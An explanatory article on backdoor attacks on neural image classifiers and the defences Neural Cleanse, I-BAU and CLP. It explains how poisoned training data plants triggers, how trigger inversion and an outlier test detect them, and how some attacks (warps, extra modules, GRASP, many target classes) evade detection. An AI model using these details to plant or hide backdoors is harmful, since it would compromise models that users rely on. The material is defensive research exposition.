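# Finding and removing backdoors in trained neural networks: Neural Cleanse, I-BAU and CLP

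## Backdoored models and what a defender has to work with

A neural network with a backdoor has been trained to behave differently when an input carries a particular pattern or transformation, called the trigger, and to work normally on all other inputs. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The attacker usually wants the classifier to assign any picture with the trigger to one chosen class, called the target class. A face recogniser with a backdoor might identify anyone who wears a certain symbol as the same person.

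Three methods published between 2019 and 2022 try to find or remove such a backdoor after training, without the poisoned training data. Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest image change that would make the model assign every image to that class, and treats an unusually small change as a trigger. I-BAU (Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning) looks for a single perturbation that makes the model misclassify many clean images, and trains the model to classify them correctly despite it. CLP (Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning) uses no images. It estimates from the weights how sharply each channel, one of the parallel feature detectors in a layer, can react to a change in the input, and switches off the outliers.

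### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

People who need a neural network often do not train it themselves. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers two such users. One sends a network design and a dataset to an outside company and gets trained weights back, and the other downloads a trained model and adapts it. In both cases, the user's only safeguard is to measure the model's accuracy on some held-out images and reject it if the accuracy is too low.

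An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering some of the training data. Suppose the network classifies handwritten digits, and the attacker picks 4 as the target class and a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The attacker stamps the square on a random subset of the training images, changes their labels to 4, and trains the network on the full set in the usual way. The stamped images show various digits, so the square predicts the label 4 better than the digit's shape does, and the network learns to treat the square as overwhelming evidence for 4. It still learns to recognise digits without the square as it would have anyway, because the unstamped images have correct labels.

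Gu and colleagues ran this kind of attack on MNIST, a standard handwritten-digit dataset, using a single bright pixel or a small pattern of pixels as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. With the single-pixel trigger, the network gave the attacker's answer on at least 99.91% of triggered images. Its error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, which got 99.5% right.

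They then used photographs of American traffic signs, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored network classified about 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the network without the backdoor. Finally, they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

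Attackers usually insert a backdoor by poisoning the training data, but an attacker who controls the training can also alter the procedure or set weights by hand. All of these attacks require access to the model or its data before the user gets the model. This distinguishes backdoors from adversarial examples, which are small image changes that fool an untampered network. Wang, Yao and colleagues add in *Neural Cleanse* (2019) that an adversarial change typically works only on the image it was made for, while the same backdoor trigger works on arbitrary images. However, some adversarial perturbations also work across many images, so a search for triggers can find perturbations that nobody planted.

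### Why ordinary testing misses it

Two numbers describe a backdoored classifier. Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of ordinary test images that it classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the target class. If $T(x)$ is the image $x$ with the trigger added, $y$ the true class of $x$ and $t$ the target class, then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\big[\,h(T(x)) = t \;\big|\; y \neq t\,\big],$$

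where $h$ is the classifier. The condition $y \neq t$ keeps out pictures that belong in the target class already. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, the paper that introduced CLP, count this way. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give a formula over the whole test set instead.

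With ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier with no backdoor scores 0% by the first definition and 10% by the second. A defence with an ASR of 2% in one paper may therefore be no better than one with an ASR of 9% in a paper that uses the other definition.

Zheng and colleagues used a patch trigger to backdoor a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network reached an ACC of 93.86% and an ASR of 100%. A user with only a clean test set could measure the ACC, which looks normal, but not the ASR.

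The user also cannot find the trigger by trying every possible patch. The patch in that experiment was three pixels by three, in colour, so it consists of 27 numbers. At the usual 256 levels each, that allows about $10^{65}$ patterns, even before counting the possible positions on the image. A practical search needs some information from the model itself.

A low ASR is not enough to show that a repair worked, either. A network that picks one of ten classes at random has an ASR of 10% and is useless. Any claim of removal needs both the ASR and the clean accuracy, but many papers omit at least one. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. They found that roughly 65% of the defences at AI conferences were reported with an ASR, but only about 48% with a clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were roughly 80% and 39%.

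### Triggers, labels and targets

The white square is a patch trigger, a small pattern that covers part of the image. A blended trigger is a faint pattern laid over the whole image. *BadNets* appeared in August 2017, and by that December *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* had reported success rates above 90% from a small number of poisoned samples. Later tests use a picture of Hello Kitty as a blended trigger.

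*WaNet* (2021) uses a slight warp of the image as its trigger instead of an added pattern. People fail to notice the warp, but the network is trained to respond to it. Which pixels change, and by how much, depends on the image. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) went further, using a second network to generate a different trigger for each image and training the classifier so that one image's trigger would not work on another. These triggers are a problem for any defence that looks for a single pattern common to all triggered inputs.

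"Frequency-based" describes two related kinds of trigger. Any image can be written as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and an attacker can define the trigger as a change to some of these waves instead of to particular pixels. An attacker can also smooth an ordinary trigger. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) found that many existing triggers leave obvious traces among the finest waves, which are weak in natural photographs, and constructed triggers without such traces. The "Smooth" attack in the I-BAU experiments uses a trigger of this smoothed kind.

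Attackers also differ in whether they change labels. An attacker who stamps the trigger on an image of a 7 and labels it a 4 leaves a wrong label in the training data, which somebody might notice. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that belong to the target class, so every label stays correct.

Attacks also differ in which class they send triggered inputs to. The white square is an all-to-one attack because every triggered image goes to class 4. An all-to-all attack sends each class to a different one, usually the next in the list, so a triggered 3 is classified as a 4 and a triggered 4 as a 5. The "single target" attack in *BadNets* is neither of these, since it turns only one chosen digit into another. For all-to-all attacks, ASR counts the triggered images that the model puts in the target class assigned to their true class.

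In an all-to-all attack, the network must recognise a 3 before it can send it to class 4, so clean accuracy (ACC) roughly limits the attack success rate (ASR). *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the I-BAU paper, reports an ACC of 86.38% and an ASR of 85.02% for an all-to-all network on CIFAR-10. An ASR below 100% in this setting is therefore not evidence of a weak backdoor.

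### What the defender holds

A post-hoc defence starts after the model has been trained. The defender has the model, including its weights, and perhaps some clean images with correct labels. The defender does not have the poisoned data and does not know the trigger, the target class, or whether the model has a backdoor. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed work at this stage. They consider this something of a worst case, because the attack has already succeeded, and want more work on cleaning data and safer training. But someone who downloads a model from a public repository controls neither the data nor the training.

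Wang and colleagues argue that a user may be unable to discard a suspicious model because they have no replacement. The task may be unusual, the training data may be unavailable, and another training service may be hard to find or no more trustworthy.

The number of clean images available to the defender varies between experiments. Zeng and colleagues assume far fewer than the defender would need to train a good model from scratch. In their main CIFAR-10 tests the defender gets 5,000, a tenth the size of the training set, and in their hardest case 100. Zheng and colleagues gave 500 clean images to the methods they compared with CLP. These images must be free of triggers and should resemble the training data. Abad and colleagues object that many defences require clean samples from the training set itself, which users of public models rarely have. They suggest it is fairer to assume that the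 defender has other images of the same kind.

According to *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which runs 32 defences against 20 attacks, Neural Cleanse and I-BAU need the model and a clean subset of data, while CLP needs only the model. All three work on the weights, so none suits a user who can only query somebody else's model. That user needs a defence like the one in *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), which requires neither the model's internals nor clean samples.

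### Detecting, recovering, removing

It helps to keep apart three things that a defender might want.

Detection means deciding whether a model has a backdoor and, ideally, identifying the target class. A detector has to be tested on clean models as well as backdoored ones, because a detector that flags every model would score perfectly on backdoored models alone.

Recovery means reconstructing the trigger. Trigger inversion does this by using optimisation to search for an input change that would act as a trigger. The result may not look like the attacker's trigger. Wang and colleagues point out that their search returns the smallest change that works, which can be smaller than the original or have a different shape.

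Removing a backdoor means changing the model so that the trigger stops working, while preserving accuracy on clean inputs. One way to do this is unlearning, which trains the model further to produce correct outputs when a trigger is present.

A method can succeed at one of these tasks without succeeding at the others. A detector can give the user good reason to reject a model but leave them without one to use. I-BAU and CLP alter a network without testing whether it had a backdoor, so applying them to a healthy model may reduce its accuracy with no benefit. Neural Cleanse attempts all three tasks, and an early error affects the later steps. If it identifies the wrong class, it then repairs the model against the wrong trigger.

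### Classifiers, encoders and their losses

Everything so far presupposes a model with classes. A classifier has two parts, which Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, write as $h = g \circ f$. The encoder $f$ turns an image into a vector of features, or embedding, and $g$ turns those features into a score $z_c$ for each class $c$. Supervised training usually fits both parts together by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For an image with label $y$ and $C$ classes, this is

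$$\ell_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\log \frac{\exp(z_y)}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} \exp(z_c)}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. The loss is 0.01 when this probability is 0.99, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. A stamped 7 labelled 4 therefore produces a large loss until the square alone can raise the score for 4. The attacker doesn't need to change the loss function, because the false labels are enough.

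Contrastive learning trains only the encoder, and uses no class labels. For each image the training program makes two altered views, say two different crops. These form a positive pair, and views of other images serve as negatives. Let $u$ and $v_0$ be the embeddings of the positive pair and $v_1, \dots, v_K$ those of the negatives. The InfoNCE loss, in the form used in *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), is

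$$\ell_{\mathrm{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{a_0/\tau}}{e^{a_0/\tau} + e^{a_1/\tau} + \cdots + e^{a_K/\tau}}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the cosine similarity of $u$ and $v_i$, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. For a positive pair with similarity 0.8 and two negatives with similarities 0.1 and 0, the fraction is about 0.51 and the loss is 0.67 at $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 0.1$, the fraction is above 0.99 and the loss is nearly 0.

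The two formulas have the same shape because InfoNCE is a classification loss. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which introduced it, describes it as the cross-entropy of picking out the positive sample correctly. The "classes" are the candidates in the current batch, which change at every step, so nothing in the trained encoder corresponds to "4" or "stop sign". CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) applies the same idea to pictures and captions, with one encoder for each, and a matching picture and caption form the positive pair.

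To get class predictions from an encoder, a user normally trains a downstream classifier on the encoder's features, using whatever labels are available. This classifier is a small network, often a single layer. The user can leave the encoder unchanged or fine-tune it at the same time.

A backdoor in the encoder can survive this step. Gu and colleagues showed this in 2017 with an encoder taken from a supervised model. They kept the convolutional layers of their backdoored network for American traffic signs and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network derived in the same way from a clean model scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger lowered accuracy generally rather than steadily pushing predictions towards one class, so the effect was weaker than the original attack, but it occurred even though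 the user had trained only on clean data.

A contrastive encoder has no target class of its own, so its ASR is undefined until someone attaches a downstream classifier and chooses the classes. The attacker has no labels to falsify and must instead get the encoder to place triggered images among the features of the intended class. Li and colleagues found that this entangles the backdoor with the encoder's normal features much more than a supervised attack does.

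## Neural Cleanse: detecting a backdoor by the smallest trigger for each class

Neural Cleanse works only on classifiers, because it finds a backdoor by comparing how much inputs must change for the model to assign them to each class. Wang and colleagues wanted to check whether a model had a backdoor before trying to remove it. The few earlier defences they found assumed that a backdoor was present and began with removal.

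### The inequality behind the method

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. Moving a picture of a 7 into the region for 4 normally takes a substantial change, and a change that works for one 7 may do nothing for a 2 or an 8. A backdoor creates a shortcut, so that adding the white square to an image of any digit moves it into the region for 4.

Let $\delta_{\forall\to t}$ be the size of the smallest single change that moves images of all other classes into class $t$, and let $|T_t|$ be the size of the attacker's trigger. If $t$ is the target class, Wang and colleagues expect that

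$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i\neq t}\, \delta_{\forall\to i}.$$

The left-hand inequality holds almost by definition. If the trigger sends every image to class $t$, a change of size $|T_t|$ is enough, so the smallest sufficient change cannot be larger. The inequality can fail only if the trigger does not work on images from at least one class.

The right-hand inequality rests on a guess that attackers choose triggers much smaller than any change that would push all images into a clean class. They have some reason to do so, since a large trigger is easier to notice. The comparison also needs enough clean classes to establish a normal size. Wang and colleagues assume that most classes are clean because an attacker who plants many backdoors in one model risks discovery.

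The method therefore assumes a small trigger, few target classes, and a trigger that works on images from any source class. Neural Cleanse tests all three assumptions, and each can fail.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

Neural Cleanse uses gradient descent to find a small change that works. It describes a candidate trigger by a pattern $\Delta$, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and colour channel $c$, adding the trigger to an image $x$ gives

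$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}.$$

The pattern replaces the original pixel where the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0. A mask value of 0.3 mixes 30% of the pattern with 70% of the original. The attacks known at the time used only zeros and ones, but Neural Cleanse allows values in between because gradient descent needs to adjust the mask in small steps.

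For a candidate class $t$, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\; \ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(x', t) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1 \qquad \text{for } x \in X,$$

where $X$ is the defender's set of clean images. The first term is the cross-entropy loss with $t$ in place of the correct label, so it falls as the model becomes surer that the altered images belong to $t$. The second term contains the L1 norm of the mask, which is simply the sum of its values. For a solid patch, this is the number of pixels covered: a 4×4 square has a norm of 16. The weights of the model stay fixed throughout, and only the mask and the pattern change.

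$\lambda$ controls how strongly the search penalizes a larger mask. If it is too low, the search returns an unnecessarily large trigger, and if it is too high, the trigger is too small to work. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the trigger keeps sending more than 99% of the clean images to class $t$. They found that detection did not depend much on the exact percentage.

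Because of this rule, a high success rate for a recovered trigger is not evidence of a backdoor. The search finds a working trigger for clean classes too, and only the size of the mask can distinguish them from a target class. In *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a study of classifiers built on CLIP, the triggers that Neural Cleanse recovered succeeded on 99.3% to 99.6% of images, whether the model was clean or had one of four kinds of backdoor.

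In the main experiments, $X$ was the training set, which a defender often doesn't have. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the detection tests with half of each model's test images, and Neural Cleanse again separated all the backdoored models from the clean ones. For one of the face recognisers, this half was 325 images of 65 people.

### From mask sizes to a verdict

With $N$ classes, the defender runs $N$ searches and gets $N$ mask norms. The remaining problem is to decide whether the smallest is abnormally small. The standard deviation is a poor yardstick here, because an extreme value inflates it. Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead, which is the median distance of the norms from their own median. If $s_i$ is the norm for class $i$, its anomaly index is

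$$a_i = \frac{\lvert s_i - \operatorname{med}(s)\rvert}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}, \qquad \mathrm{MAD} = \operatorname{med}_j \lvert s_j - \operatorname{med}(s)\rvert.$$

In a normal distribution, 1.4826 times the MAD equals the standard deviation, so the index can be read as a number of standard deviations. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its norm is below the median.

In an invented example, a ten-class model gives the norms 12, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 74, 78, 80 and 84. The median is 71. The sorted distances from it are 1, 1, 3, 5, 7, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 59, so the MAD is 7. The class with norm 12 scores $59/(1.4826\times 7)\approx 5.7$, and no other class scores above 1.3. Using the mean and standard deviation instead would give the same class a score of only about 2.8, because its own norm lowers the mean to 66 and raises the standard deviation to 19.

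If five of the ten classes are targets, the norms might be 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 70, 72, 74, 78 and 84. The median is then 45, between the two groups, and every norm is far from it. The MAD therefore rises to 29, the smallest norm scores only about 0.8, and the method flags nothing. A person reading the list would see that something was wrong, but the index cannot detect two groups of equal size.

The index is also unreliable when there are very few classes. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proves that the index is always $1/1.4826 \approx 0.67$ for a two-class model, so Neural Cleanse passes every such model as clean. The median of two norms lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it, and that distance is also the MAD. Three classes are hardly better, because the MAD is then the smaller of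 the two gaps between neighbouring norms. For norms of 60, 70 and 73, the smallest scores 2.2, although none of them looks suspicious.

The threshold of 2 is also somewhat questionable. Wang and colleagues justify it by saying that a value with an index above 2 has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier, and they read an index above 3 as a 99.7% probability that the model is infected. These percentages describe how rarely a single value from a normal distribution lies that far out, so they are not probabilities that a model has a backdoor, which would also depend on how common backdoors are.

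False alarms also become more likely as the number of classes grows. If the norms of clean classes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them would fall below the lower limit by chance. A clean ten-class model would then have roughly a one in five chance of a false alarm, and a clean 43-class model would have a more than even chance. Real norms cannot be negative and their distribution may not be symmetric, so the true rates may be quite different. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that the threshold of 2 sometimes led to very high false positive rates, and calls the choice of threshold somewhat arbitrary.

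### The 2019 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models. They made four themselves by poisoning the training data as Gu and colleagues had, with a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. One of the four classified MNIST digits, one classified German traffic signs (the GTSRB dataset), and two recognised faces (the YouTube Face and PubFig datasets). The squares covered roughly 1% to 2% of the image, and all four backdoors had an ASR above 97%.

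The remaining two models, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, came from the inventors of a different method, the Trojan Attack, which does not need the original training data. The attacker designs the trigger to excite particular neurons inside the network as strongly as possible, which ties the trigger more closely to the network's response. Both triggers covered 7% of the image. The researchers also ran Neural Cleanse on the clean version of each model, which is the same for the two Trojan models.

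All the backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. In each backdoored model, the norm for the target class was much smaller than the norm for any clean class.

| Model | Classes | Norm of the original trigger | Norm of the recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.00 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.71 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.79 |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.11 |
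| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.24 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.24 |

Neural Cleanse was less accurate at identifying the target class. In YouTube Face, it flagged the right class along with 23 clean ones, and in Trojan Square it flagged one clean class. If the norms of YouTube Face's 1,282 clean classes were normally distributed, about 29 would be flagged by chance, so 23 is unsurprising. The clean version of the same model produced no false flags, which is more surprising. Wang and colleagues argue that the false flags are not a serious problem, because the flagged classes really are easier to reach than the others and including them in the repair reduces accuracy only slightly. A user who wanted only the attacker's target could have picked the class with the smallest norm, which was correct in all six models.

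The recovered triggers worked at least as well as the originals, with success rates above 97.5%. In the four models with white squares, the recovered triggers were in the same corner as the originals and looked roughly like them, though some had pixels missing and those in colour images contained many non-white pixels. Neural Cleanse gives two reasons for these differences. The network may not have learned the exact shape and colour of the square, and the penalty on the mask removes any pixel that the backdoor can work without.

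In the Trojan models, the recovered trigger appeared in a different part of the image and looked nothing like the original. For Trojan Square, the original trigger covered 3,481 pixels and the recovered one had a norm of 311, about eleven times smaller. Wang and colleagues think that the Trojan Attack disturbs many neurons besides the intended ones, so many different patterns can set off the backdoor, and the search finds the smallest. The smaller size helped detection, because the method compares the norms of the recovered triggers, but the recovered trigger is less helpful for learning what the attacker's trigger looks like.

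In later tests, the target class stood out less. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a software library for comparing attacks and defences, includes results for eight attacks, with ten backdoored models for each. The average index for the target class was 3.08 for the BadNets attack, between 2.1 and 2.7 for five others, and below 2 for the remaining two. One of those two, which scored 1.66, optimises the trigger and the model together. The other, which scored 0.04, leaves the original network unchanged and attaches an extra module that recognises the trigger, so the network itself contains no shortcut for the search to find.

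The same tests compared recovered triggers with the real ones, which covered nine pixels. For BadNets, the recovered mask had an average norm of 4.98, and its overlap with the true trigger (the pixels they shared divided by the pixels covered by either) was 0.55. For the attack that optimises trigger and model together, the norm was 8.63, close to the true size, but the overlap was only 0.13, so a recovered trigger of the correct size may be mostly in the wrong place.

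### The cost of one search per class

The running time grows with the number of classes. On YouTube Face, Wang and colleagues took 14.6 seconds to search one class on a single graphics card, and 5.2 hours to search all 1,283. They estimated that the full analysis would take up to 17 days for models as complex as the Trojan models.

Neural Cleanse shortened the computation by stopping most searches early. Gradient descent finds an approximate trigger in its first few steps and spends most of the remaining time refining it. So Neural Cleanse ran all the searches together, ranked the classes by mask norm after each step, and tracked the 100 classes with the smallest norms. It stopped once more than half of this group had stayed the same from one step to the next for ten steps in a row. It then ran the full search only for those 100 classes and another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal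 spread of mask norms.

The early stage took 35 minutes and the full searches took another 44, for a total of 1.3 hours. The anomaly index was 3.92, compared with 3.91 for the complete analysis, and the number of wrongly flagged classes fell from 23 to 9.

Early stopping is risky if the target class's trigger shrinks slowly at first. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. TrojAI was a US intelligence research programme in which teams competed to detect backdoors in models they had not seen before. In one of its models, the trigger for the target class was still very large after the first round of optimisation and remained larger than many others until the fifth. K-Arm, a method from a team led by Purdue University, addresses this by choosing which class to work on next partly at random and partly by how fast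 its trigger is shrinking. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another scanner that searches every class.

Even so, the search can be too slow to be practical outside image classification. An object detector labels many boxes in each picture, so the search has to consider the target class, which object the attacker wants to disguise, and where the trigger goes. Reese and colleagues report that existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per object detector in a competition round that allowed ten minutes.

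### Large triggers

To test the small-trigger assumption, Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on the traffic signs from 4×4 to 16×16 pixels, in 32×32 images. The recovered trigger grew with the square. Once the square exceeded 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the recovered trigger's norm was hard to distinguish from those of the clean classes, and the anomaly index dropped below the threshold.

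The largest trigger that Neural Cleanse can detect depends on how much an image must change to be classified as a clean class. Wang and colleagues expect this change to be larger in models with more classes, because the inputs are then more distinctive. They could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image in YouTube Face, which has 1,283 classes, but only up to 18% in MNIST, which has ten.

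The trigger's complexity affected detection much less than its size. Neural Cleanse still detected the backdoor in all four models when the trigger was a square of randomly coloured pixels instead of a white square. It also detected backdoors with triangle and checkerboard triggers on the traffic signs.

A trigger can have a large mask norm and still be faint, so Wang and colleagues' point that people can spot a large trigger more easily does not hold for every trigger. It holds for a white square covering a fifth of a stop sign. But if an attacker blends 10% of some picture into a whole 32×32 image, the mask has the value 0.1 at 1,024 pixels, so its norm is about 102, the same as a solid patch of roughly 10×10 pixels. Neural Cleanse may still detect the backdoor if the model responds to a small part of the blend, as the Trojan models did with their triggers, but the inequality no longer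 gives much assurance that it will.

A warp such as WaNet's does not fit the formula. The mask and pattern insert the same colours into every image, whereas a warped pixel's new value depends on its neighbours in the original image. The search can at best find a patch that happens to have the same effect. Nguyen and Tran's image-specific triggers pose the same problem.

Later methods still use inversion but search for the trigger in a different space. According to Reese and colleagues, UNICORN optimises a transformation of the image together with the mask and pattern, so that the mask can act on the image's frequencies, for example, instead of its pixels. Its recovered triggers had an average success rate of 95.6% on eight kinds of attack. Reese and colleagues still list the assumption of a small, consistent trigger as a main weakness of inversion, although they mean small in the model's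 features, not necessarily in pixels.

### Many target classes

To test the assumption that few classes are targets, Wang and colleagues planted backdoors for more and more classes in the same model, each with its own trigger. In the traffic-sign model, detection became very difficult once more than eight of the 43 classes were targets. They could detect at most three target classes out of ten in MNIST, 24 out of 65 in PubFig and 375 out of 1,283 in YouTube Face.

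The invented ten-class example tolerates a larger share of target classes. With four targets at 12, 14, 16 and 18 and six clean classes at 70, 72, 74, 78, 80 and 84, the smallest norm still has an anomaly index of 3.6. Detection fails only when half of the classes are targets. In the traffic-sign model it failed when under a fifth were, presumably because real norms are more scattered and the index starts closer to 2.

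Most of the models could take extra backdoors without the damage that might deter an attacker from adding them. The MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig models could each have a trigger for every class without losing clean accuracy. The average attack success rate dropped noticeably only in the YouTube Face model, once about 200 classes had triggers.

The outlier test failed here, but the search still worked. In the traffic-sign model, Wang and colleagues recovered a trigger for every infected class. These triggers looked like the originals, and all had smaller norms than those for the clean classes. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender could inspect the recovered triggers by eye. This is reasonable when the triggers are neat squares, but less so when the recovered patterns are scattered pixels. Also, if every class is a target, the defender has no clean class for comparison. Neural Cleanse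 later failed on the all-to-all and seven-target attacks in the I-BAU experiments.

Neural Cleanse can miss triggers when several lead to the same class. Wang and colleagues tested nine triggers on the traffic signs, each a white square in a different position, all leading to the same class. A single run recovered only one of them, so a defender who removes the backdoor for that trigger may leave the others working.

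### Triggers that work only on some classes

An attacker can also train the model to respond to the trigger only on images from certain classes. For example, a sticker might make the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs but have no effect on other signs. The standard search is badly suited to this backdoor because it looks for a change that sends more than 99% of all images to the target class, but the trigger works only on stop signs. To send the other images there too, the search must enlarge the mask until it is about as large as the mask for a clean class.

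Wang and colleagues propose searching for a trigger for each pair of source and target classes, using only images of the source class. The outlier test then compares the norms of the triggers for all pairs. This worked on an MNIST model with a backdoor from one digit to another.

Computation time rises by a factor of roughly $N$. MNIST has 90 pairs, but YouTube Face has more than 1.6 million, and at 14.6 seconds each, testing them all would take about nine months. Wang and colleagues write that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce the factor from $N$ to $\log N$, which would shorten this to a few days, but they left the detailed evaluation to future work.

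Testing more pairs also raises the chance of a false alarm. With a threshold of 2 and normally distributed norms, about 41 of the 1,806 traffic-sign pairs would be flagged by chance, and some pairs of classes are easy to confuse. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) describes a pairwise search with a threshold of 7. The search easily detected the infected pairs in most attacks, but missed some in an all-to-all BadNets attack and in both attacks that used WaNet's warp. With the warp, the recovered triggers were small for both clean and infected pairs.

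Backdoors of this kind soon became a standard test. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) reports that the triggers in the first TrojAI round worked on images from all classes. In the second and third rounds, they worked on one class, two classes or all of them, and detectors were given no information about which.

### When the search finds the wrong thing

The inequality concerns the smallest possible changes, but the defender has only the changes that gradient descent found. If the search doesn't find the shortcut, the target class gets a large norm and the defender misses the backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that the search can get stuck on a poor solution, even with the patch triggers that Neural Cleanse was designed to find.

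Depth seems to make this worse. Qiu and colleagues ran the published code on clean and backdoored versions of four large networks, each trained separately on CIFAR-10 and on the traffic signs, for a total of eight comparisons. The trigger was a plain white patch covering 3.5% of the image. Neural Cleanse told the two versions apart in only one comparison, the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10. It flagged both versions in two of the traffic-sign comparisons and neither version in the remaining five comparisons. The trigger was small, had one target and worked on every class, so a violation of the three assumptions doesn't explain these failures.

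In the deeper networks, the recovered patterns looked less like the white patch and more like objects of the target class, which may explain the failure. Qiu and colleagues suspect that deeper networks extract more abstract features, which make the trigger harder to reconstruct. They still judged Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three detectors they examined because it worked in common cases.

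The search can also wrongly flag a clean model, because it can find small patterns that act as triggers even though nobody planted them. In *Pick your Poison*, the trigger recovered for CIFAR-10's unpoisoned airplane class resembled an actual airplane and made the model predict "airplane" almost every time. Reese and colleagues call such patterns natural triggers. They were common in the second TrojAI round and caused many false alarms.

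Natural triggers can have norms as small as planted ones, so some later detectors check how the recovered trigger acts inside the network. Ex-Ray, also from the Purdue-led team, first uses clean images to find the neurons that account for the ordinary difference between two classes. If the recovered trigger acts largely through the same neurons, Ex-Ray treats it as natural and discards it. Adding this check to Neural Cleanse raised its detection accuracy by 25%.

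With refinements like these, trigger inversion worked well in TrojAI. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew. In the first four image-classification rounds, the Purdue-led team's methods scored a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one 90% to 92% of the time. But attackers can adapt too. TrojAI researchers also built an attack called GRASP, which changes how the model responds to inputs near the trigger so that gradient descent no longer finds the trigger, even though it still works.

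## Neural Cleanse: repairing the model with the recovered trigger

When Neural Cleanse flags a class, it also gives the defender the trigger it found for that class. Wang and colleagues used this recovered trigger to reject triggered inputs, to switch off the neurons that the trigger activates, and to retrain the model so that the trigger stops working. They then tested each repair with the attacker's original trigger. A real defender does not have the original trigger and has to rely on the recovered one being a close enough substitute.

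### The neurons that carry the backdoor

Wang and colleagues looked for the backdoor in the second-to-last layer, whose outputs the last layer turns into class scores. They ran images with and without the trigger through the model and ranked the layer's neurons by how much their outputs changed. The attack still worked when the researchers kept only the top 1% of neurons and set the outputs of the rest to zero.

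The recovered trigger can therefore be useful even if it looks different from the original, as long as it activates the same neurons. It mostly did so in the four BadNets models, which have white-square triggers. In these models, the recovered trigger activated the top neurons between three quarters and nine tenths as strongly as the original did. The two triggers' top-1% sets also overlapped well, with 58% to 89% of the neurons in either set appearing in both.

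In the two Trojan models, the recovered trigger produced only about half as much activation as the original trigger, and the overlap was about 0.1, which means the two sets share only about a fifth of their neurons.

### Filtering inputs

The filter leaves the model unchanged. For each incoming image, it averages the activations of the top 1% of neurons, as ranked with the recovered trigger, and flags the image if the average exceeds a threshold. The defender sets the threshold using only clean images, based on how many of them they are willing to flag by mistake. The system can reject a flagged image or assign it a safe label.

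Wang and colleagues tested the filter on equal numbers of clean images and images with the original trigger. They set the false positive rate, the share of clean images it flagged, at 5%. The false negative rate, the share of triggered images it missed, was then below 1.63% for all four BadNets models. It was 4.3% for one Trojan model and 28.5% for the other, and rose sharply for both when the false positive rate was set lower.

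A false positive rate of 5% may be too high for everyday use. If one image in a thousand carries the trigger, the filter flags about 50 clean images for every triggered one. Wang and colleagues present the filter as a temporary defense to use while the defender repairs the model.

### Pruning the most affected neurons

Pruning a neuron means fixing its output at zero. The defender prunes neurons one by one, starting with those whose activations the recovered trigger changes most, and stops when the model no longer responds to the recovered trigger.

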